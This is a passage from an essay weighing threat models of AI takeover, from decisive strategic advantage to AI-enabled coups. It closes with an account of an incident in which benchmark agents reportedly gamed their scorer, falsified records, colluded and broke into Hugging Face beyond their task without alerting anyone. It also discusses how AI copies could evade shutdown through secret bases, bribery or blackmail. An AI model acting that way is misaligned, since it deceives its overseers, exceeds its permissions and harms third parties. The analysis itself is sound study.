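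These errors are a good reason not to dismiss a forecast just because it sounds extreme. But 18 months is a short record. If reasoning improved faster than expected, that would have raised mathematics scores, coding ability and revenue together, so several of the errors could amount to little more than one mistake. People have also overestimated progress, as Good did about the year 2000 and Hinton did about medical imaging.

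Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a bolder prediction in May 2026. According to Futunn, he gave a 60 per cent chance that recursive self-improvement will happen by the end of 2028. Clark knows far more than most forecasters about what his company's models can do, and by Todd's scoring, company leaders have been more accurate than superforecasters, but he also has a stake in the company. Todd has since extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with research plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year.

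Todd's record of past forecasts is only of limited help in judging these dates. Models' scores on a mathematics test can rise from 32 to 94 per cent while people still choose what to research, but Clark's forecast depends on AI taking over the last parts of the job too. Anthropic measured no fully autonomous work in August 2026, so there is no trend to extrapolate yet.

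## Whether greater ability becomes greater power

Even if Claude did all of Anthropic's research, Anthropic's managers could still choose what it worked on and switch it off. Power depends on more than skill. In July 1945, 70 scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, signed a petition urging President Truman not to use them on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender. The scientists understood the weapon far better than the politicians did. But the government had the money, the factories and the legal authority, and it dropped two bombs on Japan the following month.

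An AI system could likewise be brilliant at planning or hacking and still lack resources (chips, money and machines) or the legal authority to sign a contract or command soldiers. It might also lack "willingness", which for a machine need only mean that it sometimes acts against people's wishes. Writers on the subject have described four main ways that AI, or the people who control it, could get what is missing.

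| Route | Source of the resources and authority | Must the AI have aims of its own? |
|---|---|---|
| One project gets far ahead | The project's inventions, money and weapons | No, because its owners could use the lead themselves |
| Copies outnumber people | Property and machines that the copies obtain, often through human helpers | Yes, and most copies must share them |
| People gradually lose influence | People hand them over because AI does the work better or more cheaply | No |
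| A few people command the copies | The leaders' existing positions, plus AI that obeys them | No, but it must be obedient |

### When a lead becomes decisive

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* asks whether a single AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world. In his view, as summarised by Katja Grace (2014) in *Superintelligence 7*, the leader in past technological races was typically a few months to a few years ahead, which could be decisive if AI improved enormously during that lead.

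Suppose two projects improve at the same rate, but one is ahead by a time T. If efficiency doubles every D months, the leader's methods are

2^(T/D)

times as efficient as the follower's. With a six-month lead and the recent doubling time of about nine months, the factor is only 1.6. If efficiency doubled every month, it would be 64, and the leader could run 64 times as many equally capable copies on the same number of chips.

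This assumes the lead stays at six months while everything else speeds up. But followers could use AI to copy the leader's methods. If the lead shrank in proportion to the doubling time, the factor would stay at 1.6. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that a project could pull decisively ahead even without a sudden jump in ability. He later said the argument contained a big mistake, so it is weak support for Bostrom.

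The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the question with Yudkowsky in 2008, expects growth to spread across many firms and countries, because they trade with and copy one another and most progress consists of many small improvements. Hanson had spent nine years in AI research and, in a passage that Grace quotes, wrote that he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference". The transformer is a strong counterexample to that claim, because it brought large gains in efficiency. But it spread as Hanson expected, since Google researchers published the design in 2017 and their competitors soon adopted it. Open-weight models have also stayed within several months of the best closed ones. Future discoveries may spread more slowly, since the leading companies now keep many of their methods secret.

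In Grace's discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calculated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then, its output would be worth $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world economy. Leading AI companies are now much bigger than that team, and one that spent $50 billion a year would need only a 200-fold gain to reach the same output.

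Another participant objected that a project wouldn't have to outproduce the whole world, because it could try to overpower the world's armies or steal what it needed. Christiano replied that a government would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets by force than the company would be to get away with large-scale theft. His reply is persuasive as long as governments still have far more soldiers and weapons than companies.

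A government with the best AI would already have the authority and armed forces that a company lacks. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, predicts that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Chan and colleagues also think a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and warn that this could tempt its rivals to strike first.

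But military superiority doesn't always bring political control. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in six weeks but left Saddam Hussein in power for another 12 years. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not take over the world. Participants in Grace's discussion disagreed about whether it could have. One thought a ruthless attack on the Soviet Union might have succeeded. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, no small group within the bomb project could easily have done so.

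Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage. If he is right, the restraint of the 1940s is a poor guide to what an AI with its own aims would do, though it is still relevant if people control the AI.

### Outnumbering people

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI wouldn't need to be smarter than people to overpower them. He imagines that a company trains the first human-level system in about 2036, and that training it takes far more computing power than running it. The computers that trained the system could then run several hundred million copies for a year. That is 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and could find ways to run more copies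 on each one.

The number is plausible, since by the earlier estimate the world's AI chips could already run 75 million copies of a large model. It is more doubtful that the copies would act together against people. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" AI systems consistently co-ordinate to overthrow humanity, and he leaves why they would to later essays. If they don't co-ordinate, the copies are more like the staff of thousands of rival companies and governments. Grace notes that all the instances of an AI could together be far more capable than humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different people control them.

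One objection to Karnofsky is that if many companies and governments have AI, their systems will keep each other in check. He replies that this won't help if the systems all side with each other against people. That is true, but the objection disputes that they would. The experiments on AI teams don't clearly support either side, since agents colluded in some and sabotaged each other in others.

People could also switch the copies off. Karnofsky accepts that once the threat was obvious, people could attack or shut down the places with the most servers. The copies would therefore need a safe base. They might bribe or blackmail people into renting servers for them, secretly work on their own plans on a company's machines, or make a deal with a government. All of these plans depend on secrecy. If the copies needed 100 human helpers and each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting them, the chance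 that nobody would report them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

With 500 helpers, the chance that none of them reports the AI is less than 1 per cent. The odds improve if the helpers don't know who they are working for, because someone who rents servers to what looks like an ordinary business has nothing to report.

Karnofsky compares the copies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. The comparison illustrates how minds without bodies could still do harm. But people on another planet would have their own farms and power stations, while the copies would depend on power stations run by their opponents. Robots are still too unreliable to replace the people who maintain power grids and make chips. An AI trying to keep running would therefore have a reason to keep those people at work, at least until robots improved, but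 it could still take power away from them.

People could also come to depend on AI. If a country's hospitals, banks and power grid all relied on one AI system, switching it off would itself be a disaster. The off switch would still work, but people would be much more reluctant to use it.

### Losing influence without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without a plot by machines or a sudden jump in AI's abilities. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need their work. Firms need staff who can afford to live, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, pay for labour has been around 60 per cent of economic output for more than a century, and consumer spending is about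 70 per cent.

If AI could do nearly all work more cheaply than people, a firm that kept its human staff would lose business to one that didn't. Most people would lose their main source of income, and with it their influence as consumers. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Companies that had grown rich from AI could use their money to oppose laws protecting human jobs. People might also stop training for work they expected AI to take over, which would make them still easier to replace.

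This could happen even as people get richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year and 80 go to households. Years later, it produces 2,000 units and 160 go to households. Household income has doubled, but its share of the total has fallen from 80 to 8 per cent, and most production no longer serves households. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is very wealthy.

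How much power people keep depends heavily on who owns the AI. If most people held shares in it or received generous payments from the government, they could keep much of their influence as consumers and voters. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would still make more and more of the decisions, because its work would be too fast and complex for people to oversee closely. The history of oil-rich states suggests that the danger to people's political influence is real but avoidable. Several governments that rely on oil revenue give their citizens very little say, but Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil in the North Sea and has remained one.

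Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this kind of scenario includes only the feedback that makes things worse and leaves out organised resistance. People act on what they expect to happen. If enough depositors expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, the expectation that AI will take people's jobs and influence could provoke serious conflict long before AI can take them. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

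Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that those who resist AI will lose out to those who adopt it. Their argument applies better to firms than to voters, because a law can restrict every firm in a country at once, though the country may then fall behind others without such a law. Jedlička makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely. It is much less clear that resistance would succeed, and a government facing serious unrest might rely on AI even more to stay in power.

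### Commanding the copies

*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but the coup collapsed within days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, warn that AI could remove this dependence if it surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They identify three risks. A leader could make a whole AI workforce loyal only to him, for example by having military robots obey him rather than the law. Someone could tamper with the training of systems used by a government or an army so that they were secretly loyal to that person. And a small group could keep the most powerful AI to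 itself. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies, and that even established democracies would be at risk.

This kind of takeover can happen without machines rebelling, and in some respects it works best if they obey perfectly. Research that makes AI follow instructions more reliably therefore reduces the danger from AI with its own aims, but could increase the danger from whoever gives the instructions. Chan and colleagues also warn that automating important state functions could reduce the number of people whose co-operation a leader needs.

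People who use AI to stage a coup might not keep the power they seize. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and couldn't easily use people to supervise it. If the AI had aims of its own, it could then take power for itself.

A coup of this kind would still need physical force. Until machines can patrol streets and guard buildings, the plotters need people to do it, and those people can refuse, though the plotters could use AI to deceive or watch them. The plotters would also need better AI than the courts, the rest of the army and the opposition had. If open-weight models stay about six months behind the best models, that lead might not matter much at today's pace, but it could be decisive if AI improved much faster.

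El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, considers fears of a machine takeover a distraction from the power that a few companies already have. He reports that four firms control 90 per cent of computing power. Epoch AI's estimate is lower, but computing power is highly concentrated by either figure. El Louadi is right that recognising this concentration requires no speculation about superintelligence. The concentration would also make an AI-enabled coup easier, so people who worry about machines and people who worry about companies both have reason to limit it. But owning chips doesn't give a company the right to command anyone, and governments can still tax, regulate or break up the company.

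### Can people keep AI capable but weak?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that the debate should be about power, defined as the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as people did thousands of years ago, but they have far more power because they have better knowledge and tools, including AI. On this view, an AI system can become extremely capable without becoming powerful, provided that people limit what it may do, monitor it and keep the ability to stop it. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's effects on society to arrive slowly because organisations take time to adopt new methods, predict that a growing part of human work will consist of controlling AI, and regard superintelligence "as incoherent as usually conceptualized".

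The distinction between intelligence and power is sound, and it exposes a gap in Good's argument, which focuses on the machine's ability to design machines and barely addresses how that ability would give it power. But the history of human technology can also support the opposite conclusion. If knowledge and tools made people powerful, then AI that produced new knowledge and tools much faster could make either the AI or its owner very powerful, depending on who controlled the results.

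Cunningham and colleagues give some reasons to expect delays. The fastest gains could stay confined to AI research, and political or regulatory constraints could slow AI's deployment elsewhere. Both would give people time to prepare. However, a company or army that checks every decision its AI makes will be slower than one that doesn't. People could therefore give AI more authority than they think wise, because their rivals have already done so.

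People can also use AI to defend themselves. If an AI can find a flaw in a program, the program's developers can use the same AI to find and fix the flaw before attackers exploit it. Chan and colleagues therefore think defenders could keep pace with attackers in computer security, but they are less optimistic about biology. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person. They also note that AI could make the world more stable if it helped most in areas where defence has the advantage. Defenders need access to good enough AI, which is not guaranteed.

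### Apes and conquistadors

Writers often use historical comparisons instead of explaining how superior ability would lead to power. Cold Takes compares a world run by AI with today's world, which is "run by humans rather than other animals". The comparison shows that a physically weaker species can dominate a stronger one through planning and co-operation, even if the stronger one does not understand what is happening.

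Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people were rare and had little effect on other apes. They became dominant as their numbers and shared knowledge grew, so their dominance doesn't show that a cleverer individual defeats a less clever one. AI could gain numbers and knowledge much faster, since people can copy it and it starts with human knowledge. But people can do things to AI that chimpanzees could never do to humans. As long as they remain willing and able, they can build it, choose what to teach it, read its messages and cut off its electricity.

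The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires seem closer to the case of AI because both sides were human and a small group won. A participant in Grace's discussion offered them as an example of a decisive strategic advantage, since a few hundred men had twice conquered millions. Others replied that European diseases had killed many of the Spaniards' opponents and that many local people had joined the invaders.

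The local allies make the comparison more worrying in one respect. They joined the Spaniards because they had enemies of their own, and wrongly expected to keep a privileged position afterwards. Kokotajlo argued in the same discussion that an AI takeover might similarly look like a war between groups of people, with AI advising one side and ending up in charge. People who compete with each other may well be more willing to rely on a dangerous ally than people who face a common threat.

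Unlike the conquistadors, who could live off the land, AI needs computers and a constant supply of electricity. It also has no obvious equivalent of the diseases that the Spaniards brought by accident. The famous conquests are also a biased sample, because people remember the expeditions that succeeded. In 1528, about 300 Spaniards marched inland through Florida with similar advantages in weapons, and only four of them reached Mexico. At most, the conquests show that a small group can sometimes defeat a much larger one if its opponents are divided, but not how often to expect this.

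### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, many AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a real attack on another company. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. Each agent was supposed to work alone and break into a practice program using one particular flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken in the required way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for each other.

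Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and gained access to its private data. Once the attack had begun, more than 90 per cent of the agents using the message board took part.

The agents seem to have mainly wanted a passing score. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the right answer to any task, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted a solution or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. In fact, OpenAI's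 version of the scorer never checked their methods, so they could have submitted the answers they already had.

The agents co-operated much better than most of the AI teams in laboratory experiments. They divided up the work, and one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. But agents sometimes undid each other's work, and one announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. According to one researcher, OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations. This may explain some of their behaviour, but the investigation didn't cover how it arose.

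Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few limited what they did. One vetoed another agent's proposal to email a stranger for access to data, and the other agent complied. But ethical doubts rarely stopped them. None alerted a human, and in about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered doing so. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The false entries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests aimed at fooling the scorer, but people rely on the same kind of record to supervise AI.

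The attack faded on 12 July, when many agents, including its main co-ordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some of the remaining agents noticed that they had lost access and decided to wait.

According to Lawfare, Hugging Face described the attack publicly on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, suspecting that a leading AI laboratory was behind it. About five days after Hugging Face detected the attack, OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. Hugging Face had also used AI in its defence, but Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that it could not use the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic and had to rely on Chinese ones. Frustration over this led Nvidia and more than 40 other organisations to form an alliance to develop open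 security tools. METR called for independent investigations of such incidents, including into whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Commentators disagreed about what to call the agents and whom to blame. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called them a "civilization", a word that Semafor's *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) describes as controversial. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026) argues that such language distracts people from OpenAI's failures. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, similarly says that basic engineering precautions would have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomy lets the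 company avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from a term for accidents that are to be expected in complicated systems whose parts affect each other quickly.

Better precautions might well have prevented the attack, but the agents still co-operated. The incident is strong evidence that hundreds of copies can work together for days on something their developers didn't want, without anyone telling them to. It weakens the objection to Karnofsky that copies would be too disorganised to act as a group. It also shows that limiting an AI's permissions, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, works only if the limits hold.

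The episode is much weaker evidence that AI can gain lasting power. The agents were skilled and willing to break rules, but they ran on OpenAI's chips, used other people's accounts, and had no authority over anyone. They lost their access within days. They shared a narrow goal because they faced the same kind of test, which is very different from sharing a plan to rule people.

The investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI's agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, and their intrusion into the company's own systems continued after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither. It also did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in different circumstances.
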